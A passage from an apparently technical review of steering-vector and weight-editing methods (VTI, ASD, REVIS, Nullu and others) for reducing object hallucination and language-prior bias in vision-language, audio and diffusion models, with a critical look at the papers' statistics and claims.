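### Vectors from text can help a model see

Directions extracted from text can improve a multimodal model's visual understanding, even if the model's bias also comes from text. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They extracted vectors from text-only language models, such as Gemma2-2B, without using any images, and added them to vision-language models built on those same models, such as PaliGemma2-3B.

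To find a direction for spatial relations, Gan and colleagues averaged the hidden states at words marked as expressing a spatial relation, then subtracted the average over the other words in the same sentences. They compared this mean difference with a linear classifier and with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states down into a large dictionary of directions. They used 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual skills, to choose a layer and strength, and held out 150 for testing.

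With the mean difference, accuracy on spatial relations rose from 76.0 to 83.3% in PaliGemma2-3B and from 73.3 to 80.7% in Idefics3-8B. Counting improved by at most 3.3 points across all the methods. On 150 questions, a gain of 7.3 points is eleven more correct answers, so these results alone would be weak evidence. Gan and colleagues then tested five other datasets with the same layer and strength, using a few dozen questions from each only to decide whether to steer the image tokens, the text tokens or both. The mean difference raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points across three models, compared with 1.0 for the best prompt they found. This reverses the pattern in text-only models, where prompting normally beats steering vectors, as Zhengxuan Wu (2025) notes in *On representation steering*.

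One result, on CLEVR (computer-generated scenes of simple shapes), inflates that average. Idefics3-8B's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0% on CLEVR, but by only two points on the related Super-CLEVR. The model could evidently count already, and the vector seems to have removed an obstacle specific to CLEVR. Without CLEVR, the average gain is roughly 4.5 points, still well above the gain from prompting.

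A vector derived from text can also do harm by overriding what an image shows, much as a language prior would. Gan and colleagues showed PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added a "red" direction from Gemma-2-9B to the image tokens. As they increased the direction's strength, the model's answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The counting and spatial vectors represent a task without specifying an answer, which may be why they help.

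Text can improve the image tokens even without steering. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) placed a description of the task before the image and trained classifiers to tell from an object's image tokens whether the task was about that object. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance in every layer when the preceding text was empty or merely described objects. Models like LLaVA-1.5 normally read the image before the question, so their image tokens cannot pick up information from the question. When the text comes first, removing everything it contributes to the image tokens would also remove the information about which object to look at.

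## The view that one steering vector is enough

The simplest way to use a steering vector against the language prior is to compute it once and add it to the hidden states for every picture. Fifty to a hundred captioned images are enough to compute the vector, and applying it takes one addition per token at each edited layer, whereas VCD has to run the model twice. A developer can strengthen or weaken the effect by changing one number, and setting that number to zero restores the original model.

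There is also a mathematical argument for it. Adding a constant vector $v$ preserves every difference between hidden states at the edited layer:

$$(h_1 + v) - (h_2 + v) = h_1 - h_2$$

A single steering vector shifts every input's hidden state by the same amount, so the difference between the states for a bus and a dog stays the same. Projection deletes any part of that difference that lies in the removed subspace. The drawback of using a single vector is that the correction can't vary with the input. It is therefore enough only if most errors need roughly the same correction, and if that correction does little harm to answers that were already right.

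### VTI: directions from fifty examples

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced visual and textual intervention (VTI), the method that later work most often builds on or competes with. When they added noise to pictures without changing what the pictures showed, about 15% of the image encoder's features varied widely. Averaging the features over several noisy copies reduced hallucination, whereas noise alone tended to increase it. They concluded that models hallucinate partly because they are too sensitive to unstable visual features. Averaging many copies of each new picture would be slow, so they measured the effect of averaging on a few examples and turned it into a vector.

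Liu and colleagues compute this visual vector by hiding random patches of an example image, averaging the encoder's hidden states across 50 copies masked this way, and subtracting the state for the intact image. VTI also has a text vector for the language model. To compute it, they pair each image with an accurate caption and a false one, and subtract the last token's state under the false caption from its state under the accurate one. They used GPT-3.5 to help write the false captions by suggesting objects that often occur alongside the real ones.

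VTI's visual and text vectors are each the first principal direction of the differences across examples. "One vector" is a loose description of the method, because VTI adds one text vector at each layer of the language model and a separate visual vector for each image token at each layer of the encoder. It also has two strengths to tune.

The text vector is the first principal direction, though some later descriptions present it as a plain average, which is apparently a weaker method. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and Zou, ICLR 2025) compared the two on the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 61.46% of its answers without steering, 57.96% with the average and 51.04% with the first principal direction. Using three principal directions also gave 51.04%, which is the paper's most direct evidence that one is enough.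 But steering with one direction reduced the number of hallucinated answers by only ten, so the test could easily miss a modest benefit from further directions.

The explanation for the visual vector is less convincing than the results. Liu and colleagues motivate the vector with mild noise, but they compute it with a mask ratio of 0.99. If that ratio is the share of patches they hide, the masked copies contain almost none of the image, and the vector points from the full image towards the hidden one. To counter a language prior, one would add a vector pointing the other way, so any benefit would need another explanation.

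The text vector is more clearly connected to the language prior, since the false captions contain objects that usually appear with the real ones. Adding the vector also made generated words attend less to earlier text and more to the image, as expected. But both halves of the contrast include the image, so the vector separates accurate captions from inaccurate ones, which is a broader distinction than reliance on the image versus reliance on text.

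On 500 images, VTI lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 51.0 to 35.8 and its CHAIR_I from 15.2 to 11.1. The visual vector alone lowered CHAIR_S to 43.2, and the text vector alone lowered it to 41.0. Recall rose slightly, from 75.2% to 76.8%, so VTI avoided the large loss of real objects that SHARP caused in the same model. However, *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) finds that VTI also changes when captions end. In a separate grid of tests, CHAIR_S kept falling as the strengths of the two vectors rose, reaching 21.8 at the highest setting. Liu and colleagues report no recall for that grid, so it doesn't show how strong the vectors can safely be.

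The results on POPE depend heavily on the baseline. VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial questions from 76.0% to 82.6%. But in 2026, another team tested the same 7-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Accuracy was 83.2% without steering and fell to 81.8% with VTI.

### Activation Steering Decoding: two pushes in opposite directions

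A steering vector can be computed from a model's own mistakes instead of false captions. In *Activation Steering Decoding*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2025) had each model describe 1,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset with labelled objects, and marked every sentence that named an object missing from the picture. For each layer, their vector is the mean hidden state of tokens in unmarked sentences minus the mean hidden state of tokens in marked ones.

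Su and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B to check that the two groups differ. With 20,000 training tokens, accuracy reached 82.5% in the middle layers. This may overstate how well hallucination can be detected from the states. They sampled individual tokens for training and testing, so neighbouring tokens from one sentence, which share a label, could appear in both sets. Hallucinations also become more common late in a caption, rising steeply around the 80th token, so a classifier could score above chance from token position alone.

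Simply adding the vector worked only at low strength. On POPE questions about COCO photographs, accuracy rose by up to 1.8 points at a strength of 0.3. At 0.5, it fell about 3 points below the unsteered model on questions about one other image collection and 3.5 points on another. Su and colleagues therefore run the model twice, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and contrast the scores:

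$$z_{\mathrm{ASD}} = (1+\alpha)\,z_{+} - \alpha\,z_{-}$$

This is the VCD formula, with the normal run replaced by one steered away from hallucination and the blind run by one steered towards it. A rough calculation shows why it tolerates more steering. Let $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ be the two strengths, and suppose that for small pushes the scores change in proportion, so that $z_+ \approx z + \lambda_+ g$ and $z_- \approx z - \lambda_- g$ for some vector $g$. Then

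$$z_{\mathrm{ASD}} \approx z + \big[(1+\alpha)\lambda_+ + \alpha\lambda_-\big]\,g$$

The best strengths on POPE were $\lambda_+ = 0.2$ and $\lambda_- = 0.4$. With $\alpha = 1$, contrasting the two runs changes the scores as much as a push of 0.8 would, but neither run's hidden states move by more than 0.4, so they are distorted less.

On 500 images, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S fell from 51.0 to 40.0, while recall fell by 0.8 points. Computing the vector from only 100 images gave a CHAIR_S of 40.4, which supports the claim that a few examples are enough. Scores for general ability also rose, from 31.1 to 33.8 on MM-Vet and from 35.4 to 38.8 on MMMU. Accuracy on the COCO part of POPE rose from 85.1% to 88.0%, but the second figure is probably somewhat too high because it is the best result from a grid of steering strengths that Su and colleagues tested on the same questions.

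The second run added only 12 to 19% to the generation time because the two runs can share a batch. The increase would be larger on a server that already fills its batches with other users' requests.

### REVIS: keeping the prior out of the vector

Another approach is to strengthen the image's contribution instead of contrasting true and false captions. In *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, Li and colleagues (2025) used VISTA to reinforce visual information in the hidden states and reported about 40% less hallucination in open-ended answers. In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that the obvious vector for this purpose, the difference between states with and without an image, still contains some of the language prior, so a strong push along it amplifies the prior as well as the visual information.

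REVIS tries to separate the two with five conditions. In each, the model reads a request to describe the picture, followed by a prewritten reply, and Wu and colleagues record the hidden state of the last token. A prime marks the blind conditions.

| State | Image | Reply that the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| $h_{\mathrm{true}}$ | yes | accurate caption |
| $h_{\mathrm{false}}$ | yes | caption with hallucinated objects |
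| $h'_{\mathrm{true}}$ | no | accurate caption |
| $h'_{\mathrm{false}}$ | no | caption with hallucinated objects |
| $h'_{\mathrm{refuse}}$ | no | statement that there is no image |

The raw visual vector compares the accurate caption with and without its image. The prior vector compares a hallucinated caption with a refusal, both without an image. The bars denote averages over 100 examples:

$$v_{\mathrm{raw}} = \overline{h_{\mathrm{true}} - h'_{\mathrm{true}}}, \qquad v_{\mathrm{prior}} = \overline{h'_{\mathrm{false}} - h'_{\mathrm{refuse}}}$$

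Wu and colleagues use the state $h_{\mathrm{false}}$ to show that accurate and hallucinated captions give visibly different states in the deep layers. They do not use it to compute either vector.

Next comes a Gram-Schmidt step, which subtracts from the first vector its component along the second:

$$v_\perp = v_{\mathrm{raw}} - \frac{v_{\mathrm{raw}}\cdot v_{\mathrm{prior}}}{\lVert v_{\mathrm{prior}}\rVert^2}\,v_{\mathrm{prior}}$$

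Suppose $v_{\mathrm{raw}} = (4, 2, 2)$ and $v_{\mathrm{prior}} = (2, 2, 0)$. Their dot product is 12 and the squared length of the prior vector is 8, so the step subtracts 1.5 times the prior vector, or $(3, 3, 0)$. The result is $v_\perp = (1, -1, 2)$, whose dot product with $v_{\mathrm{prior}}$ is zero.

Adding $v_\perp$ with a strength of 1.6 to a hidden state $h = (1, 3, 0)$ gives $(2.6, 1.4, 3.2)$. The dot product with the prior vector is 8 both before and after. REVIS therefore leaves the prior component of the hidden state unchanged and adds visual content in other directions, which is meant to outweigh the prior. Projecting the hidden state itself would instead remove that component.

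### Where and when REVIS steers

REVIS edits a single layer. To choose it, Wu and colleagues ask the model yes/no questions about objects in 100 other COCO images and collect the hidden states behind right and wrong answers. They define the risk of a state as its negative cosine similarity with the visual vector:

$$R(h) = -\cos(h, v_\perp)$$

REVIS chooses the layer to steer by searching backwards from the last layer and stopping at the first one where wrong answers have a higher average risk than right answers. Its detailed algorithm adds a line that picks the layer with the largest gap in average risk, which may be a different layer. The rule selects the next-to-last layer in both LLaVA models. Only one layer of processing remains after that, so REVIS works much like VCD with an averaged vector in place of a second run.

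The choice of layer matters a great deal. In LLaVA-1.5, steering at the selected layer gave a CHAIR_S of 30 and an MM-Vet score of 33.5. Steering one layer later gave 51 and 12.3, and one layer earlier gave 41 and 29.7. This sensitivity weakens the claim that the method has only one number to tune.

REVIS adds the vector only when the current token's risk exceeds a threshold, which Wu and colleagues set at a percentile of the risks they measured for correct answers. In the small example, the state $(1, 3, 0)$ has a risk of 0.26, whereas $(3, 0, 2)$, which points much more along $v_\perp$, has a risk of −0.79. With a threshold of 0, REVIS would edit only the first.

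How much the threshold helps depends on the model. Removing it changed almost nothing in Qwen2.5-VL, where CHAIR_S stayed at 25 and MM-Vet was slightly higher. In LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR_S rose from 26 to 34, which is worse than the unsteered model's 30. In LLaVA-1.5, generation collapsed, and one caption ended up repeating the word "until" endlessly. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) presents a related method that uses attention to decide when to steer. It finds that low attention to the image predicts hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's captions. The method steers only when attention falls below a threshold, and makes the correction larger the further it falls.

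### What REVIS achieves

Wu and colleagues compared REVIS with their own implementation of VTI and with several decoding methods. Here are the results for three models, with captions of up to 512 tokens.

| Model | Method | CHAIR_S (lower is better) | CHAIR_I (lower is better) | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | unsteered | 31 | 8.13 | 70.18 |
| | VTI | 35 | 7.49 | 56.38 |
| | REVIS | 25 | 8.23 | 72.16 |
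| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | unsteered | 30 | 7.49 | 46.97 |
| | VTI | 29 | 6.10 | 43.44 |
| | REVIS | 26 | 6.32 | 47.48 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | unsteered | 54 | 15.78 | 35.92 |
| | VTI | 35 | 15.58 | 32.94 |
| | REVIS | 30 | 14.16 | 33.53 |

The CHAIR_S scores come from only 100 images, so the 19% reduction that Wu and colleagues highlight on Qwen2.5-VL is a difference of six captions. If REVIS had corrected ten captions and spoiled four others, for example, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.18, so chance is a serious possibility. Wu and colleagues also tried six strengths between 1.0 and 2.0, and CHAIR_S varied between 25 and 30 without a clear trend. The 25 they report is the best of the six scores, which average 27.7.

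But the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance. CHAIR_S fell in all seven models tested, including one with 32 billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 produced 24 fewer captions with a hallucination, and the other models produced two to seven fewer. REVIS probably does reduce the number of captions with a hallucination, though by much less in recent models than in LLaVA-1.5, the older model that most of this research uses.

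The captions that still contain false objects may not be any better than before. On Qwen2.5-VL, CHAIR_I did not improve, so about the same share of mentioned objects was false, but these were concentrated in fewer captions. If the captions mention as many objects as before, the 25 faulty ones each contain, on average, about a quarter more false objects than the earlier 31 did. This fits an objection by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, that steering vectors reduce hallucinations but make the remaining ones more severe. They attribute this to steering only while the model writes, when each error can lead to the next.

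The POPE results are more troubling for a method meant to reduce the language prior. On the adversarial questions, which come closest to testing that prior, REVIS raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 87.1 to 87.8%. The model correctly answered "yes" for 86.4% of the objects that were present, up from 79.9%, but the figures imply that it also answered "yes" for 10.8% of absent objects, up from 5.7%. SHARP had a similar effect on LLaVA-NeXT. For REVIS, the same calculation gives a rise from 7.5 to 9.8% on LLaVA-NeXT and from 11.8 to 16.2% on LLaVA-1.5. All three models thus became more likely to answer "yes" about absent objects, and their accuracy improved only because they also missed fewer real ones.

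REVIS's advantage over VTI is largest on general ability. VTI lowered Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score by almost 14 points, mostly through losses in knowledge (58.6 to 39.9) and writing (59.0 to 37.8), although its mathematics score rose. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to the prior mixed into VTI's vector. However, VTI also edits every layer at every token, while REVIS edits one layer at some tokens, and they did not test VTI's vector under REVIS's conditions. They also define the VTI vector as an average, so their version may differ from the published one. On LLaVA-1.5, the losses were similar, at 3.0 points with VTI and 2.4 with REVIS, which Wu and colleagues describe as stable.

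In the paper's measurements, REVIS took about 0.025 seconds per token, the same as the unsteered model, while VCD took about twice as long.

### Does the prior vector measure guessing?

Wu and colleagues interpret $v_{\mathrm{prior}}$ as the direction of ungrounded guessing. This is plausible, since a model that describes a picture it has not received can only be guessing, and admitting that there is no picture is the right response. But the two kinds of reply also differ in topic, format and probably length, since one describes a scene and the other is one of five stock sentences, such as "I don't see any image here." All of these differences can affect the state of the last token.

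The five conditions allow us to split the vector in two:

$$v_{\mathrm{prior}} = \overline{(h'_{\mathrm{false}} - h'_{\mathrm{true}})} + \overline{(h'_{\mathrm{true}} - h'_{\mathrm{refuse}})}$$

The first part compares false captions with true ones. Without an image the model cannot tell which is which, so this part can reflect only the wording and how plausible the objects sound together. The second part is the difference between describing and refusing, and involves no hallucinated captions. It is probably much larger, because two captions of the same scene resemble each other far more than either resembles a refusal. Wu and colleagues recorded all of these states but do not report the size of either part. They could also have tested whether REVIS works equally well with a prior vector built from true captions. If it did, the vector would be capturing something unrelated to hallucination.

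They also assert a high cosine similarity between the raw visual vector and the prior vector without reporting its value, although their argument depends on it. They refer to a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that does not preserve angles. The cosine might instead be negative, because the raw vector *subtracts* the state of a blind description and the prior vector *adds* a very similar one. If the sighted description, the blind description and the refusal formed an equilateral triangle, the cosine would be −0.5. The raw vector would then already point away from the supposed prior, and the Gram-Schmidt step would remove a useful push against it. The cosine could also be positive, for instance if refusing, describing blindly and describing with an image lie roughly along one line in that order. The step would then remove a general push towards describing things.

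The evidence that the Gram-Schmidt step helps is that Qwen2.5-VL began to produce empty or repetitive text at a strength of about 0.7 with the raw vector, while the perpendicular vector was still usable at 1.6 and above. This comparison is not quite fair, because the step also shortens the vector and the published equations do not restore its length. In the small example, $v_\perp$ is half as long as $v_{\mathrm{raw}}$. If the cosine were 0.9, a strength of 1.6 with the perpendicular vector would move a state no further than 0.7 with the raw one. Comparing vectors scaled to equal length would settle whether the step improves stability, ideally with a third vector perpendicular to a random direction.

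When steered with $v_\perp$ at a strength of 1.5, LLaVA-1.5 answered only "image.jpg)" to a request to describe a girl with a tennis racket. Wu and colleagues speculate that the vector encodes the abstract idea of an image. That fits how they computed it, since the main thing 100 unrelated photographs have in common is the presence of a photograph. It would also explain why steering makes the model more likely to say that it sees things, whether or not they are there.

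Comparing tokens within a single reply avoids the refusals. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) measures how much each token's log-probability changes when the image is removed, then subtracts the average state of the least affected tokens from that of the most affected. The steering vector is the first principal component of these differences across examples. Both groups come from the same text, so style and format largely cancel. But the method ranks tokens by the size of the change and ignores its sign, so tokens that the image makes more likely are grouped with tokens that the image makes less likely.

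### Audio models and diffusion models

Audio-language models can neglect a recording just as vision-language models neglect a picture. Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, tested a remedy on two models with 1,024 attention heads each, the parallel units that carry out attention. They selected the 20 heads whose attention to the audio best predicted whether an answer was right. For each question they ran the model with the recording and with silence of equal length, and took the difference between the hidden states at the layers containing those heads. They then added a weighted average of these differences to the final hidden state:

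$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h_{\mathrm{final}} + \beta \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\big(h_\ell - h'_\ell\big)$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the fraction of the selected heads that are in layer $\ell$. If the sum contained only the final layer, the result would be VCD's shift, apart from normalisation and the filter on implausible words.

Glazer and colleagues report that accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about speech, sounds and music rose from 49.2 to 57.3% in Qwen2-Audio and from 64.5 to 69.4% in R1-AQA. Choosing 20 heads at random gave gains of only about two points, so it matters which layers supply the difference. These results are good evidence for amplifying what the non-text input contributes, but not for using a single fixed vector. The method computes a new vector for every recording, which requires a second run and gives up the main practical advantage of a fixed vector. The models also only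 had to choose one letter, so the test does not show whether the edit would work over a long answer.

A diffusion vision-language model instead starts with a row of identical mask tokens and replaces several at each step until the answer is complete. Hong, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse*, found that when such a model has few steps, it tends to repeat words such as "the", and a handful of common tokens account for over 95% of the repetitions. They trace this to a prior in the mask token. As the model processes a mask token without any context, the token's hidden state ends up close to that of the average word embedding, the mean of the input vectors for all words in the vocabulary.

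Hong and colleagues find a prior direction without using example images or captions. They pass the average embedding through the layers, use PCA to find a three-dimensional subspace in the resulting states, and take the direction of the final state within it. At every position still masked, they weaken the state's component along that direction. The more closely the state aligns with the direction, the more they weaken it, up to 10% in the model LLaDA-V and 30% in LaViDa. This prior is narrower than the language prior discussed elsewhere because it favours words that are common in any text, regardless of the question.

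The method, combined with a change to how the model encodes word positions, lowered LLaDA-V's CHAIR_S from 29.4 to 27.0 and its CHAIR_I from 9.5 to 8.3 on 500 images. On AMBER, the descriptions covered as much of the picture as before. The suppression step alone raised LLaDA-V's score for detailed captions only from 59.8 to 60.0. It raised the same score from 8.3 to 56.1 for LaViDa, whose captions were badly degraded without it.

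Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with random directions, a control that the papers on VTI and REVIS lack. On a test where LaViDa describes a marked region of a picture, changing word positions alone scored 39.5. Adding suppression along the average embedding raised this to 44.0, but so did suppression along either of two random directions. On open-ended questions, the average embedding scored 46.5, compared with 45.1 and 41.6 for the random directions. Most of the benefit of suppression in the first test therefore came from making a small edit to the masked states, whatever its direction.

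## The view that the bias is a subspace to be projected out

Models invent many kinds of objects, and an imaginary dining table in a kitchen probably shifts the hidden state differently from an imaginary pedestrian in a street. A single vector is a poor correction for both. Suppose half of all errors shift the state by $(2, 0, 0)$ and the other half by $(0, 2, 0)$, so the mean difference is $(1, 1, 0)$. Subtracting this mean from a state that is off by $(2, 0, 0)$ leaves an error of $(1, -1, 0)$, and subtracting it from a correct state creates an error. Projecting out both axes removes either error, but it also removes any useful information along those axes.

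There is some evidence that one concept can take up several directions. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) looked for toxicity in the text model GPT-2 by computing an SVD of the differences between toxic and harmless texts. They then multiplied the resulting directions by the unembedding matrix to see which words each one favours. The top two directions favoured swear words and insults, while the next two favoured words from news and politics. Projecting out only the top direction would therefore have missed part of the toxicity, and projecting out all four would have removed ordinary topics as well.

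### Nullu: from caption pairs to a weight edit

Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Nullu*, a paper from CVPR 2025, adapted this method to object hallucination. They took their data from LURE, an earlier project in which GPT-3.5 rewrote accurate captions to include objects that were likely but absent. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on each image twice, once with the true caption and once with the false one, and average the hidden states over the tokens at each layer.
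2. Subtract the true average from the false one and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix $D$.
3. Compute the SVD $D = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ and keep the first $k$ columns of $V$. Yang and colleagues call the subspace they span the HalluSpace.
4. Project the weights of the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately:

$$W_{\mathrm{new}} = (I - VV^{\top})\,W$$

Here $W$ is the matrix through which the MLP adds its result to the hidden state. Yang and colleagues describe the third step as principal component analysis, but they do not centre $D$, so the mean difference stays in the data and may dominate the first direction. They edit the upper half of the network, layers 16 to 32, and choose $k$ by search, settling on 4 for LLaVA-1.5, 8 for MiniGPT-4, and 16 or 32 for mPLUG-Owl2.

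The new matrix has the same shape as the old one, so the model runs as fast as before and needs no extra code. But the edit is the same for every input. If the MLP produces the vector $m$ just before the multiplication by $W$, it now adds $Wm - VV^{\top}Wm$, which has no component in the HalluSpace. If the kitchen really does contain a dining table and part of the MLP's signal for it lies in the HalluSpace, the model loses that part too.

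The method therefore depends on true descriptions needing little of what lies along $V$. The theory in the *Supplementary materials for Nullu* assumes this by treating the state for a false caption as the state for the true one plus a hallucinated component and noise. The SVD can't confirm the assumption, because it ignores the signs of the differences, so swapping all the true and false captions would give the same subspace. Uppaal and colleagues present this insensitivity to labels as an advantage, and in their tests mislabelling half the pairs hardly affected their edit but harmed DPO. But it also means that the HalluSpace contains whatever distinguishes the two captions, whether that comes from the false one or the true one. Comparing how far the states for true and false captions extend along $V$ would show which of the two it reflects more.

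### How well Nullu works

When captions were limited to 64 tokens, the share containing a hallucinated object (CHAIR_S) fell for all three models. BLEU measures a caption's overlap with human-written captions.

| Model | CHAIR_S, greedy | CHAIR_S, beam search | CHAIR_S, Nullu | BLEU, greedy → Nullu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 15.2 | 15.72 → 15.69 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4 | 30.1 | 21.4 | 14.57 → 14.81 |
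| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 15.01 → 15.45 |

Nullu is usually compared with greedy decoding, which slightly overstates its benefit. For LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, Yang and colleagues combined Nullu with beam search, which keeps three candidate texts at each step and reduces hallucination by itself. Against beam search alone, the reductions are 4.3 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 8.7 for MiniGPT-4. For mPLUG-Owl2, where they used a single beam, the reduction is 7.3 points. The LLaVA-1.5 result is the least certain, since its greedy baseline had a standard deviation of 2.8 points over three runs. Beam search is also somewhat slower than greedy decoding, so the score of 15.2 requires longer generation, even though the edit itself adds no inference time.

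The 64-token limit matters more. Su and colleagues found that hallucinations rise steeply around the 80th token, so these captions end before that rise. When *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* tested Nullu with a limit of 512 tokens, CHAIR_S fell only from 48.8 to 44.8.

Nullu does not seem to work by making the model mention fewer objects. In an offline version of POPE, which checks captions of up to 256 tokens for the benchmark's objects, LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned 63.6% of the objects that were present with Nullu, compared with 64.2% with beam search alone. mPLUG-Owl2's captions mentioned slightly more with Nullu than without it.

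On the ordinary POPE questions, Nullu had the effect one would want from a correction of the prior, and which REVIS lacked. The adversarial results imply that LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to 28% of absent objects after the edit, down from 33%. For MiniGPT-4 the share fell from 87% to 45%. However, both models also said "yes" to fewer objects that were really there, so they may simply have become more cautious. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate caution from discernment. With $z$ for the inverse of the normal distribution function, it measures discernment as

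$$d' = z(\text{share of "yes" when present}) - z(\text{share of "yes" when absent})$$

$d'$ barely changed for LLaVA-1.5, going from 1.68 to 1.71. It rose from 0.78 to 0.91 for MiniGPT-4 and from 1.39 to 1.50 for mPLUG-Owl2, which did not answer "yes" less often when the object was present. So most of MiniGPT-4's 11.5-point gain in accuracy on these questions came from reducing its tendency to answer "yes" to nearly everything. That gain is useful, but a one-line change to the decision threshold might have produced much of it.

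The same explanation could account for an odd result on MME, a general benchmark that also uses yes/no questions. LLaVA-1.5 improved most at reading text, from 75.8 to 121.7 out of 200, although the caption pairs concern invented objects and not writing. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the weaker language prior.

When Nullu edited layers 16–32 of LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S was 15.2, compared with 16.2 for layers 24–32, 18.2 for 28–32 and 16.4 for 31–32. The scores don't change steadily with the number of layers edited, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise. Editing only the last two layers gave around three quarters of the full benefit, so a good part of Nullu's effect, like that of REVIS, probably comes from changing word scores directly.

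### Is the HalluSpace the language prior?

Yang and colleagues say that HalluSpace is closely related to language-prior bias, and their main evidence is a list of words. They multiplied the HalluSpace directions by the unembedding matrix, as Uppaal and colleagues had done for toxicity, and listed the ten words with the highest scores. In the middle layers these include "notable", "left", "background", "another" and "tables", and near the end they include "in", "position", "closer" and "nearby". LLaVA-1.5 also often used many of these words when describing distorted images, a form of blind input. It used them less after the edit, as it did under VCD.

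This overlap shows that Nullu and VCD have a similar effect on vocabulary, but it is weak evidence about the cause of hallucination. Words like "left" and "background" are frequent in any detailed description, including accurate ones, so a direction unrelated to the prior could decode to them too. A false caption that adds a chair has to say where it is, which may be enough to bring in words for position. Yang and colleagues also chose which directions to show, and picked the ones that decode to frequent words. And because the SVD does not fix the sign of a direction, the words at its opposite end could equally well be its meaning.

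The kind of word is also surprising, because a prior that adds a dining table to every chair should decode to objects, and "tables" is the only object among the words listed. The interpretation could be rescued by supposing that "another" and "nearby" tend to introduce an invented object, so that a model which avoids such openings hallucinates fewer objects. The HalluSpace would then represent a style that leads to hallucination rather than an expectation about what kitchens contain.

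Nullu may also remove some general word frequency, since it removes directions that decode to "in" and "the". In their work on toxicity, Uppaal and colleagues found that the average hidden state of their harmless texts decodes to commas, "and" and "the", and they remove this direction from the differences before the SVD. They call the step centring, though it does not subtract the mean row. When they left it out, GPT-2 began to write nonsense and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 32.5 to 94.9. Nullu's formula has no such step, but its stable BLEU scores rule out damage on that scale.

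Yang and colleagues also took 100 pictures on which Nullu had corrected a hallucination and computed the difference between the model's states before and after the edit. The difference's component in the HalluSpace was ten times as large as that of a random vector. But the edit works by deleting components in the HalluSpace, so the difference is bound to have a large component there, and the same would be true of any four directions deleted in this way. The figure is also not especially high. A random vector with 4,096 entries has about 3% of its length in a four-dimensional subspace, so ten times that is about 31% of the length, or a tenth of the squared length.

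A more direct test would compare a model's states with and without the image. If the HalluSpace held the language prior, the states should have a larger component in it when the image is missing. Projecting it out should also help most on images that contradict the prior.

### The claimed link to preference training

Yang and colleagues also argue that Nullu does something similar to DPO. Their derivation, which follows one by Uppaal and colleagues, replaces the model with a single matrix $W$ that scores a word $y$ as $o_y^{\top}Wh$, where $o_y$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. With $h^{+}, y^{+}$ for the state and word of the hallucinated answer and $h^{-}, y^{-}$ for the true one, they write the gradient of the first training step as

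$$-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i}\Big[o_{y_i^{+}}\big(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\big)^{\top} + \big(o_{y_i^{+}}-o_{y_i^{-}}\big)\big(h_i^{-}\big)^{\top}\Big]$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The first term contains the difference between hallucinated and true states, which is what Nullu estimates by SVD and removes.

The argument has a gap. For simplicity, the derivation covers only one-word answers. But DPO compares two answers to the *same* prompt, so the states $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are identical before the first word, and the term that is supposed to link the methods is zero. It is nonzero only for later words, once the two answers have diverged. The loss as printed also has an easily corrected sign error that makes it reward the hallucinated answer.

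Even for longer answers, the gradient and the edit act on different sides of the matrix. The factor $(h^{+}-h^{-})^{\top}$ changes how $W$ responds to its input, and the matching projection would be $W(I - VV^{\top})$. With states as column vectors, Nullu's formula instead limits what $W$ adds to the hidden state. Yang and colleagues switch to row vectors in part of their theory, which hides the mismatch. *VCE* (2026), a related weight edit based on visual contrast, projects on the input side and reports accuracy gains of about half a point on object presence in the same three models.

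The evidence for the link is better in text models. Uppaal and colleagues computed DPO gradients in GPT-2 and found that far more of each gradient lay in their toxic subspace than chance would predict, especially in later layers and with more training pairs. Something similar may hold for hallucination, but that would not show that Nullu weakens the language prior, because Chen and Li found that a vision-language model trained with plain DPO learns a great deal from text alone.

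### CIPHER: keep the caption and change the image

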